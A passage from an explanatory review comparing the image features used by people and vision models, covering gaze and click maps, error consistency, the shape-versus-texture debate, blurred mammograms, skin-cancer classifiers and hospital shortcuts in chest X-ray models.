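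A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), questioned these tests. The search found alternative weights separately for each text, which does not show that any trained model would produce them all. Another possible explanation also does not make the first one wrong. Still, the weights alone cannot show which patches caused the model's output. By the time a model applies the weights, the numbers for one patch may already include information from other patches, and later steps may not use what a heavily weighted patch contributes.

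### Comparing a model's map with a person's

To compare a model's map with a map of where a person looked, researchers often use rank correlation. They rank the n patches of the image from most to least important on each map, and take the difference d between the two ranks of each patch. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the two sets of values. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Suppose a person spends 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% of the time on four patches. A model that weights them 25.3%, 25.1%, 24.9% and 24.7% scores 1, although it barely distinguishes between them. A model that weights them 20%, 70%, 9% and 1% scores 0.8, although its attention is as concentrated as the person's.

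People's maps differ from one another, so researchers usually divide a model's score by a noise ceiling. They often convert each correlation r with the Fisher transform first, which stretches the scale near 1 and makes correlations more suitable for averaging:

z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

normalised score = z(r between model and people) / z(r between people)

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) used this measure in a Princeton study, *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They built four models that caption photographs. Each combined one of two kinds of encoder, which processes the image, with one of two kinds of decoder, which writes the words. The encoders were a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same filters across the image, and a vision transformer (ViT), which compares patches of the image with one another. The decoders were an LSTM,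 an older design that carries a running memory from word to word, and a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. All four models learned from the same captions.

The researchers tracked the eyes of 49 students as they looked at 200 photographs with people in them. For the "describe" task, 22 students described the scene. For the "social" task, the other 27 chose a person in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to. The models did both tasks, and the researchers averaged each model's attention weights over the words of its caption. A Transformer decoder has 32 sets of weights, so they used the set that best matched human gaze and checked that choice on held-out images.

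On the social task, the model with a CNN and an LSTM had an average correlation of 0.243 with a student's gaze, while two students' gaze maps had an average correlation of 0.272. The Fisher transform turns these into 0.248 and 0.279, and dividing one by the other gives about 89%. (Correlations this small hardly change under the transform, and dividing the original figures also gives 89%.)

| | Gaze score, social | Gaze score, describe | Similarity of maps between tasks | Patches in effective use, of 196 |
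|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN + LSTM | 89% | 89% | 0.745 | about 195 |
| ViT + LSTM | 81% | 83% | 0.767 | about 195 |
| CNN + Transformer | 74% | 60% | 0.344 | 91 to 118 |
| ViT + Transformer | 57% | 47% | 0.349 | 121 to 148 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 0.658 | 18 to 26 |

The two models that scored closest to human gaze spread their attention almost evenly over the whole image, while people concentrated on about a tenth of it. These models also changed their attention less between the two tasks than people did. A model can therefore score high and still use a different strategy from people. The Transformer models had more concentrated attention, but its location matched human gaze less closely, and it changed more between tasks than people's did.

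The evidence on spread is stronger than the evidence on change. The human figure of 0.658 comes from comparing the average maps of two groups of students, and noise left in those averages lowers it. Correcting for this with the formula for averaged ratings in the previous section would raise it to roughly 0.74, close to the LSTM models' figures. This kind of correction could not explain the difference between 195 patches and 26.

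Much of the high score also came from people's tendency to look at the middle of any picture. On the describe task, a fixed map of where students looked on average in the other photographs scored 94%, higher than any of the four models. On the social task, marking every person scored 98%. When Christian and colleagues corrected for the tendency to look at the middle, the best model's scores fell from 89% to 68% on the social task and 54% on the describe task.

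A model could in principle score above this ceiling, which is only the average agreement between two people. By the square-root rule from the previous section, a map of everything people's gaze has in common would have a correlation of about 0.52 with one student's gaze, more than twice the best model's 0.243.

### What human maps leave out

Gaze has further problems as a record of the cues a person used. Müller and colleagues point out that striking but irrelevant objects and the centre of the screen attract the eye. People also take in a good deal through peripheral vision, and they look at things they then dismiss. Christian and colleagues note that people have to explore a new picture to find out what is worth describing, while the models in their study receive the whole picture at once. A diffuse map may score well partly because it covers the places people explored.

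When people are asked to mark the important parts of an image, they can leave out useful ones. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) divided 300 photographs into 50 segments each and asked people to click on the segments that helped them recognise the object, in order of importance. A second group then saw the segments one at a time and guessed what the object was. Within five segments, the second group recognised 33 of the objects when the order came from people, 62 when it came from one network's importance map, and 21 and 16 when it came from two other networks' maps. The people choosing segments tended to click on the object itself and leave out useful context, such as the face and hands of a woman wearing a kimono.

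A poor match between a human map and a model's map is therefore ambiguous. Müller and colleagues list three possible reasons for it: the model uses unsuitable parts of the image, its map misrepresents what it uses, or people are wrong about which parts matter. In a 2023 study they describe, people's gaze was a better guide to what a network needed than four methods designed to explain that network, so at least some of the apparent difference between people and the network came from the network's maps.

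### Error consistency

Another approach ignores the inside of the model and asks whether it fails on the same cases as a person. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement. Suppose two judges have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on the same n cases, and on e of them they are either both right or both wrong. Then

observed overlap: c_obs = e / n

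overlap expected by chance: c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means the judges share no more errors than chance would produce given their accuracies, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases. In the two invented hospitals, the radiologist and the model each caught 16 of 20 cancers, so c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. At the first hospital, they were both right about 12 of the cancers and never both wrong, so c_obs is 0.6 and κ is −0.25. At the second, they agreed on every case, so κ is 1, even though the radiologist and the model were the same as at the first.

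A κ value describes a pair of judges on a particular set of cases. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, just as two sorting programs can use different procedures and always produce the same list. In one of their tests, κ was 0.068 between a standard network and people, and 0.331 between people. A value as low as 0.068 is evidence against a shared strategy, but it doesn't show which features differ. *LAION-C* (2025) later tested newer models on heavily distorted pictures and found values between 0.15 and 0.45.

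Kappa also works badly when one judge is much more accurate than the other. If a person is right on 75% of cases and a model on 95%, they must disagree on at least 20%, and κ cannot be higher than about 0.27. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its κ with people must approach zero. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using cases that people get right about half the time. It also reports that even with 400 cases, the margin of error spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap earlier work had reported between people and machines. When the data were reanalysed for that paper, the general gap held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

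This affects the silhouette test from the first section, in which 34 models were more accurate than people and four of those also matched people's errors. Accuracy limits how high κ can go, so some of the other 30 models may have scored low partly because they made so few errors. Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy does not determine κ, and models with the same accuracy can still score differently. The test used only 80 pictures, so the exact number of models that reach the human level is also uncertain.

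### Odd-one-out choices

Researchers usually measure representational alignment, or agreement about which things are similar, by showing people three images and asking which is the odd one out. For a model, they take the list of numbers it produces for each image and calculate the similarity of each pair:

similarity(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

In each set of three images, the two most similar images form a pair, and the remaining one is the model's choice. The score is the share of sets on which the model and a person choose the same image. The largest collection of human answers has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, according to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023).

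Some sets are easy (a cat, a dog and a candelabra), and others have no obvious odd one out (a knife, a table and a candelabra). In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) estimate a noise ceiling of 67.22% from 1,000 sets, each judged by 25 people. Guessing gives 33.3%, which matters when researchers normalise the score. A model that agrees with people on 50% of sets reaches 74% of the ceiling but covers only about half the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

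A single score also doesn't show why people and a network made their choices. Mahner and colleagues worked out which properties best predicted people's choices and which best predicted a network's. People chose mostly by meaning, such as whether something was food or an animal, while the network relied much more on visual properties such as colour and shape.

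## Do people and models use the same features in everyday images?

Most people need no training to recognise a cat or a shovel in a photograph. Studies of everyday images use ordinary viewers, who are experts only in that everyone is practised at seeing. These viewers are much easier to recruit than radiologists, so researchers have millions of human judgements and can compare them with dozens of networks at once.

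### Where people click

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with people on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Most of its human data came from ClickMe, a game in which a player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and the player's partner, a neural network, tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. The clicks of many players form an importance map, which gives the probability that a player clicked on each pixel.

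Fel and colleagues measured how well people agree by splitting the players into two random halves 1,000 times and comparing the halves' maps. The average correlation was 0.66. They then made a gradient map for each network and divided its rank correlation with the human map by 0.66. DenseNet121 matched people best, at 38% of the human level, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached only 22%. BagNet33, which classifies a photograph from patches 33 pixels wide and is 63% accurate, matched people just as well as ConvNeXt.

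People mostly clicked on the object itself, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps took in more of the surroundings. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than a single fixed map of everyone's average clicks, which is strongest near the middle. (Christian and colleagues found a similar weakness in their captioning models.)

The clicks may not record what people themselves use, because players choose regions for a network partner and could learn what helps it. But the same trade-off appeared with 200 photographs from an older game in which both players were people. It also appeared in a more direct test of what people use, in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. The pictures revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that players had marked as important.

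*Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* found that people tend not to click on an object's surroundings, even when these help identify it. A network that uses the surroundings may therefore seem less similar to people than it is. The maps of what the networks use could also mislead, because gradients miss important spots when a score is already near its maximum. This may happen more often in more accurate networks.

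Two of the same researchers and a colleague later reviewed the ClickMe maps and two sets of recordings from a part of monkeys' brains that responds to objects, and found a similar rise and fall in all three (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*). In one set of recordings, networks predicted brain activity better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, and then worse as it rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people at labelling ImageNet, predicted brain activity about as well as a network from 2019. These trends describe the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, not typical networks.

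On the ClickMe maps, the trend changed with a network trained to keep its answer when someone slightly alters an image to fool it. This fits the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned from patterns that people overlook. A network that cannot rely on such patterns has to find others, which may be closer to what people see.

The same review reports that as networks have become more accurate, their errors have become more like people's. A network can therefore become more similar to people in which pictures it gets wrong, even as it becomes less similar in which parts of a picture it is sensitive to.

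### Shape or texture?

An importance map shows which parts of an image matter, but not which features in those parts are used. In the best-known attempt to find out, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

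Networks can do well on ImageNet without using shape. A network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels has the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, so its architecture had not forced it to use texture.

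Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test's design biased both people and networks towards the answers they gave. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and it included colours and bits of outline. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have made them think of shape.

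Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another problem when they asked 88 people to name the shapes or textures in such images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed at 0.73 on the shapes but only 0.29 on the textures. If many people could not make out the textures, some of the 95.9% may reflect people naming the shape because it was all they could recognize.

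Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs, instead of setting shape against texture. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into tiles and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they smoothed it with a filter that keeps edges, and to remove colour, they turned it grey. Twenty people and 12 networks named the objects, with people seeing each image for 200 milliseconds. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

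| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

People and networks all did worst with 36 tiles, which break up the parts of an object as well as its outline. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. Modern training removed much of the difference between ResNet-50 and people. CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, came closest to people overall.

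Tests that put two features in conflict measure which one a network follows, while tests that remove a feature measure how much the network needs it in an ordinary photograph. Suppose a network can recognise an elephant by either its outline or its skin, and the skin gives the stronger signal. The network will label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", so it seems to go by texture. But if a researcher smooths the skin in a photograph of a real elephant, the network can still use the outline, and its answer does not change.

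Removing information has a difficulty of its own, because shuffling tiles may simply do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this with an index of damage:

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The researchers calculate it from a fixed set of image statistics, without using the networks they are testing. An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as they were before the images were altered. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks in the study lost more accuracy when blur removed texture than when warping disrupted shape, which again suggests that they rely on texture.

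But Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They warped the images instead of shuffling tiles, and they used ordinary blur, which removed more shape than the edge-preserving filter in Burgert and colleagues' measurements. Even before Jiang and colleagues matched the damage, four of the five networks lost more from blur than from warping. The new alterations may therefore explain the different result as much as the matching does.

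The dispute is also partly about words. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte says, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale." On that view, "local shape" and "texture" both refer to small-scale detail, and the basic ResNet-50 depends on it much more than people do. A network can rely more on shape than on texture and still rely on texture more than people do. In Burgert and colleagues' own results, people lost about 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%.

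### Meaning and appearance

Tests like these cover only the properties that researchers think to alter. Mahner and colleagues avoided this limit in their odd-one-out study by deriving the properties from the choices themselves. Their network, an older convolutional one called VGG-16, made 20 million choices about photographs of the same 1,854 kinds of object that people had judged. A statistical model needed 68 dimensions to predict people's choices and 70 to predict the network's.

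Similarities between objects reconstructed from the human dimensions had a correlation of 0.55 with those reconstructed from the network's dimensions. Mahner and colleagues then paired each human dimension with the closest one from the network. The highest correlation between paired dimensions was 0.80, and the rest declined gradually from there. Some pairs seemed to mean the same thing but did not. For example, on an animal dimension, the network gave low scores to some pictures of animals and high scores to cages and mesh.

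To see what drove each choice, the researchers deleted one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted choice changed. The network relied more on appearance than people did, who relied mostly on meaning, and this difference was even larger in the choices than in the list of dimensions. People and the network often picked the same odd one out for different reasons, so the share of matching choices can overstate how much they have in common.

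This does not show that people recognise objects by meaning. Choosing the odd one out of a guitar, an elephant and a chair involves thinking about what the objects are, but people may not need to do that to recognise a chair. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people's basic object recognition also depends mostly on visual properties.

### Features that people fail to learn

People and networks have had very different experience before they take any of these tests, which might explain the differences between them. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) therefore taught both to sort unfamiliar figures, made of coloured patches, into five categories. In the main experiments, a figure's overall shape predicted its category in 80% of the training images, while a second feature predicted it in all of them. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the position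 of one coloured patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

ResNet-50 relied almost entirely on the second feature. Twenty-five people did each task, and in three of the four tasks they relied on shape. When these people saw figures that had the second feature but no coherent shape, they were right 18% to 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In the fourth task, the second feature was the colour of the whole figure, and 18 of the 25 people used it.

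A preference for shape cannot fully explain this. When the researchers removed shape, people learned to use patch size to some extent but still guessed when the category depended on one segment or one patch. The network learned all four features. In a final experiment, the researchers told people which feature to use, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and offered a larger bonus. The people who had to use one segment or one patch still did no better than chance. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task overloads working memory, since people have to compare several colours and remember which goes with which category.

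The researchers also tested a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs that Geirhos and colleagues had used to encourage the use of shape. When another feature predicted the new categories better than shape did, the network used that feature, even when the researchers retrained only the last of its 50 layers. Training can therefore give a network a human-like bias that later training removes. People kept relying on shape, but adults have had a lifetime of practice with it and the tasks were short. The final experiment had only 300 training images and ten people in each group. With enough practice, people can learn to use less obvious features, as radiologists do when they learn to read the texture of breast tissue.

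### Do newer models still differ from people?

Most of the networks in these comparisons only label photographs. Vision-language models answer questions about images, so a researcher can give the same model different goals. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested two such models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, on 4,887 scenes. Zhang told the models either to search for an object, such as a stop sign, or to study the scene for a memory test, and asked them to point to the places they would look. Zhang then compared these points with the eye movements of people who had done the same tasks, with ten people per task. The table gives the average correlations for Gemma.

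| Gemma's task | Was the search object in the scene? | Correlation with people doing the same task | Correlation with people doing the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Memory | Yes | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Search | No | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Memory | No | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Gemma's choices changed with the goal much as people's did, and Qwen's results were similar, although neither model had special training on these eye movements. The difference between 0.70 and 0.16 is partly due to the task being easy, since both the person and the model go straight to a stop sign if there is one in the scene. The difference is much smaller in scenes without the object, which are a better test because the model has to infer where the object would probably be. In those searches, the order in which the models listed places was almost unrelated to the order in which people looked at them.

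Even a perfect correlation would show only that a model can predict where a person would look, not that it uses what is there when it answers a question about the scene. Zhang found that the models' attention weights changed with the goal in the same way, but matched people's gaze less closely. Attention weights are also poor evidence of what changes an answer.

It is uncertain whether the trade-off between accuracy and human-like importance maps holds for current models. The evidence comes from networks that label photographs, and EVA-02, one of the few networks in the 2025 review that beat people, is three years old. Outside researchers also cannot run the gradient test on most commercial models, because it requires access to a model's internal calculations.

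On other measures, training on captions or very large image collections seems to bring networks closer to people. CLIP stayed within about three percentage points of people in every column of Burgert and colleagues' test, and Mahner and colleagues found that it depended less on visual properties than other networks did. Kim and colleagues made a new set of images with clearer shapes and textures. They scored networks separately on shape and texture by averaging 1/rank, where rank is the correct label's position in the network's list of guesses. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on very large collections, relied more on shape. Within each family, the more accurate models were better at using both shape and texture. The four exceptions in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, all recent commercial models, also fit this pattern.

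A network can score as more human-like without having learned more human-like features. Imagen, an image generator that researchers had also used to label pictures, made unusually human-like errors, which some researchers attributed to learning to generate images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* traced the effect to a resizing step that blurred the pictures. Without further training, ordinary networks made even more human-like errors when given pictures blurred by the right amount.

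The training goal also affects how closely a network matches the ClickMe maps. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept a network's layout and data fixed and varied the balance between two goals, labelling pictures and learning what pictures look like in general. The network matched the maps best when the second goal had 30% of the weight, and did worse with either goal alone. Fel and colleagues trained networks directly on the ClickMe maps, a method they call the neural harmonizer.

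## Do doctors and medical image models use the same features?

Anyone can say which parts of a photograph matter for identifying a cat or a shovel. This is harder with medical images, because even specialists may not know every sign of a disease.

### Blurred mammograms

The New York University study by Makino and colleagues compared radiologists with networks by blurring mammograms. It used 720 screening exams, which showed 1,440 breasts, 62 of them with cancer. Ten radiologists each read every exam and said whether each breast contained a cancer. They saw each exam only once, because remembering it could have influenced their answers. For each reading, a program randomly picked one of nine levels of blur, from none to a level that removed most detail finer than about 4 mm. Five networks, trained on sharp images from different random starting weights, read every exam at every level.

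Since each radiologist saw each exam at only one level, the researchers used a statistical model to fill in the missing combinations:

P(reader says "cancer") = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The other terms stand for the type of lesion (b), the particular case (μ), the blur (γ) and the reader's habits (ν). A negative γ means blur makes readers less likely to say "cancer". The researchers also measured how well the answers separated cancers from other cases at each level of blur.

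The researchers analysed two kinds of lesion separately. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium, and blur made both the radiologists and the networks worse at finding them. Blurring removes the fine detail that makes up the specks, so this result cannot show whether radiologists and networks use different features. Soft tissue lesions, such as lumps, are larger and stay visible when blurred. Blur had almost no effect on the radiologists' judgements of these lesions, but it made the networks less confident and less accurate.

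The difference disappeared when Makino and colleagues pooled the two kinds of lesion. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. It gives the share of cancers found in sharp and in blurred images, with equal numbers of each kind of lesion.

| | Calcium specks | Soft tissue lesions | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80% → 40% | 80% → 80% | 80% → 60% |
| Networks | 80% → 60% | 80% → 60% | 80% → 60% |

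Anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that blur affects radiologists and networks in the same way.

The networks had not been trained on blurred images, so they might have been reacting to the unfamiliar blur. To check, the researchers trained new networks on blurred images. These separated soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images, but heavy blur still made them worse on calcium specks. So for soft tissue cancers, the original networks relied on fine detail when other features in the same images would have worked about as well.

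To find out where this detail was, the researchers had seven radiologists mark up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image from 120 of the exams. The researchers then blurred either the marked regions or everything else. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything else hurt the original networks about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring the marked regions hurt them less. But the marked regions were small boxes, so blurring everything else altered far more of the image.

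### Do radiologists ignore fine detail?

Makino and colleagues describe the fine detail in soft tissue lesions as "ignored by radiologists". That seems to conflict with the half-second experiments, in which radiologists lost most of their ability to spot abnormal mammograms when only coarse detail remained.

The two results may concern different sizes of detail, since what counts as fine in one experiment is coarse in the other. Raat and Evans showed mammograms about 10 cm tall on the screen. They concluded that the signal lies mainly in patterns that repeat 0.5 to 2 times per degree of the viewer's field of vision. At their viewing distance, a degree covers about 1 cm of screen. If each mammogram showed about 20 cm of breast, those patterns repeat every 1 to 4 cm on the breast, and the strongest blur in the New York study would have left them almost unchanged.

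The evidence that radiologists were unaffected is also weak. The study included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so its ten radiologists gave about 33 readings at each of the nine levels. Even with more readings, a radiologist who can recognise a lump by either its fine texture or its overall shape would give the same answer when the texture was removed. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that radiologists with time to inspect a soft tissue lesion can manage without detail finer than about 4 mm.

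The marked regions also leave out some of what radiologists use. Radiologists respond to tissue with no visible lesion in it, and *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* links this response to changes in the texture of the breast. A network that uses tissue outside the marked regions may be using a shortcut, or it may have learned cues similar to those radiologists use.

### Five skin cancer classifiers

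Blurring tests one property that the researchers chose in advance. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generated images to look for features nobody had listed (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection came from smartphone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition.

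For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to alter a picture x until the classifier f gave it a chosen score c. If G(x, c) is the altered picture and c₀ is the score of the original, training pushes the generator towards

f(G(x, c)) ≈ c and G(G(x, c), c₀) ≈ x

The first condition ensured that the alteration changed the verdict. The second required the generator to be able to undo its changes, which kept the altered picture close to the original. The researchers trained another network to distinguish altered pictures from real ones, which pushed the generator to make realistic changes. In this way, they made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each picture.

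Two dermatologists examined these pairs without knowing which version was which. They said which one looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed. They first described the differences in their own words, and the researchers later turned these descriptions into a list to choose from. The final set covered 100 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 92 ordinary photographs. Each image had one pair per classifier.

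| Feature | Dermatologists' view | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the growth | Suggests melanoma | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope pictures |
| More colours in the growth | Suggests melanoma | Usually towards malignant |
| Irregular network of pigment | Suggests melanoma | Towards malignant for three classifiers on dermatoscope pictures |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Not an established sign | Varied between classifiers |
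| Hair on the surrounding skin | Not an established sign | Usually towards benign on dermatoscope pictures, sometimes malignant on photographs |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Not an established sign | Varied between classifiers |
| Darker surrounding skin | Not an established sign | Towards malignant on photographs |

The dermatologists noticed darker pigment more often than any other change, so they and the classifiers shared one of the main cues for melanoma. But how often the dermatologists recorded a feature is only a rough guide to its importance to the classifiers, because a subtle change that the dermatologists missed could still have a large effect on a classifier.

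The generator could also change several things at once, so DeGrave and colleagues tested pinkness separately. The pink added by the generator often covered the whole picture evenly, which suggested a difference in lighting or camera settings. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope pictures and ran the classifiers again. As in the generated pairs, pinker pictures got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant scores from Scanoma. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change a diagnosis. The evidence for most of the other features is weaker because the researchers could not reliably alter them one at a time.

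Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which version looked more malignant, on both kinds of picture, but it was not the most accurate classifier. SIIM-ISIC was more accurate on the ordinary photographs, even though it had not trained on any. Five classifiers are too few to show that agreement and accuracy generally conflict, but these results do show that one classifier can agree with doctors more than another does and still diagnose less accurately. Scanoma also responded to pinkness and to the texture of the surrounding skin, so a classifier can agree with dermatologists and still use doubtful features.

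Doctors and models that use the same features can also make the same mistakes. Scanoma wrongly flagged a harmless growth because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists among the researchers said they would have ordered a biopsy for it.

### Radiologists' marks and importance maps

An easier way to compare doctors with models is to check whether a model's importance map covers the area a radiologist marked. Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle did this for chest X-rays and mammograms in *Is our attention misplaced?* (January 2026). They reported agreement of 88% and 95% for convolutional networks, and 95% and 97% for vision transformers.

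These figures are weak evidence of agreement. Zhu and colleagues divided both maps into marked and unmarked pixels and counted the share of pixels on which the maps matched, including those marked in neither. If a radiologist marks 3% of an image and the model's map marks nothing, they agree on 97% of the pixels. On a healthy image where the radiologist marks nothing, a blank map scores 100%. The researchers also mapped the convolutional networks by covering parts of the image and the transformers by tracing attention weights, so the difference in agreement between the two kinds of network may come from the mapping methods.

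A stricter measure of overlap would avoid the problem with blank areas but could still mislead. *MedicalPatchNet*, a study of chest X-ray models, gives the example of an enlarged heart. Radiologists outline the whole heart, while a model's map may highlight only the edges that best distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one. The overlap would be poor, even though the radiologist and the model may both be judging the heart's size.

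### Hospitals and scanners as shortcuts

Some features that models use have nothing to do with the patient's body. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two places combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Much of its success came from telling the two places apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

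A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. It responded strongly to the metal tokens that staff place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks also use an X-ray's hospital of origin to diagnose pneumonia. They trained networks on equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, varying how common pneumonia was at each but keeping the overall rate at 5%. The table gives the networks' AUC on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

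| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two places | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the two hospitals they were trained on, but this advantage disappeared on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern at the two training hospitals is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

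Training a model at a single hospital may not solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used machines from a different manufacturer. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use where an X-ray was taken as a clue to the diagnosis.

Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that COVID-19 models relied on features unrelated to the disease, and they warn that good results on outside data are not enough to rule this out. Some shortcuts exist nearly everywhere. A model that identifies collapsed lungs by the presence of chest drains may pass a test in another country and still miss untreated patients.

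Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond to only one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 patients from others, the property is available as a shortcut. This happened with a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not with three collections curated by medical professionals.

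Newer foundation models, which learn from large image collections before being adapted to a particular task, also record where an image came from. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, studied one that reads tissue samples, using images of the same prostate tissue taken by two scanners. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal numbers into 3,840 entries and identified those that best distinguished the scanners. They then switched off some of these and trained a simple classifier to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within five years.

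The entries that identified the scanner overlapped little with those that predicted relapse. Switching off 3,500 of the model's 3,840 entries raised the classifier's average AUC only slightly, from 0.614 to 0.622, on samples prepared or scanned in four unfamiliar ways, and results got worse on one of the four. But Witte and colleagues trained the relapse classifier on images from only one scanner, so it could not have learned to use differences between scanners to predict relapse. The benefit might be larger where the scanner and the disease are correlated, as the hospital and pneumonia were in the X-ray study.

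### Do models learn clinical concepts without labels?

If a model finds the features doctors use without anyone naming them, those features are probably prominent in the images. Researchers can look for them in a model with sparse autoencoders, and the results so far are clearer for anatomy than for disease.

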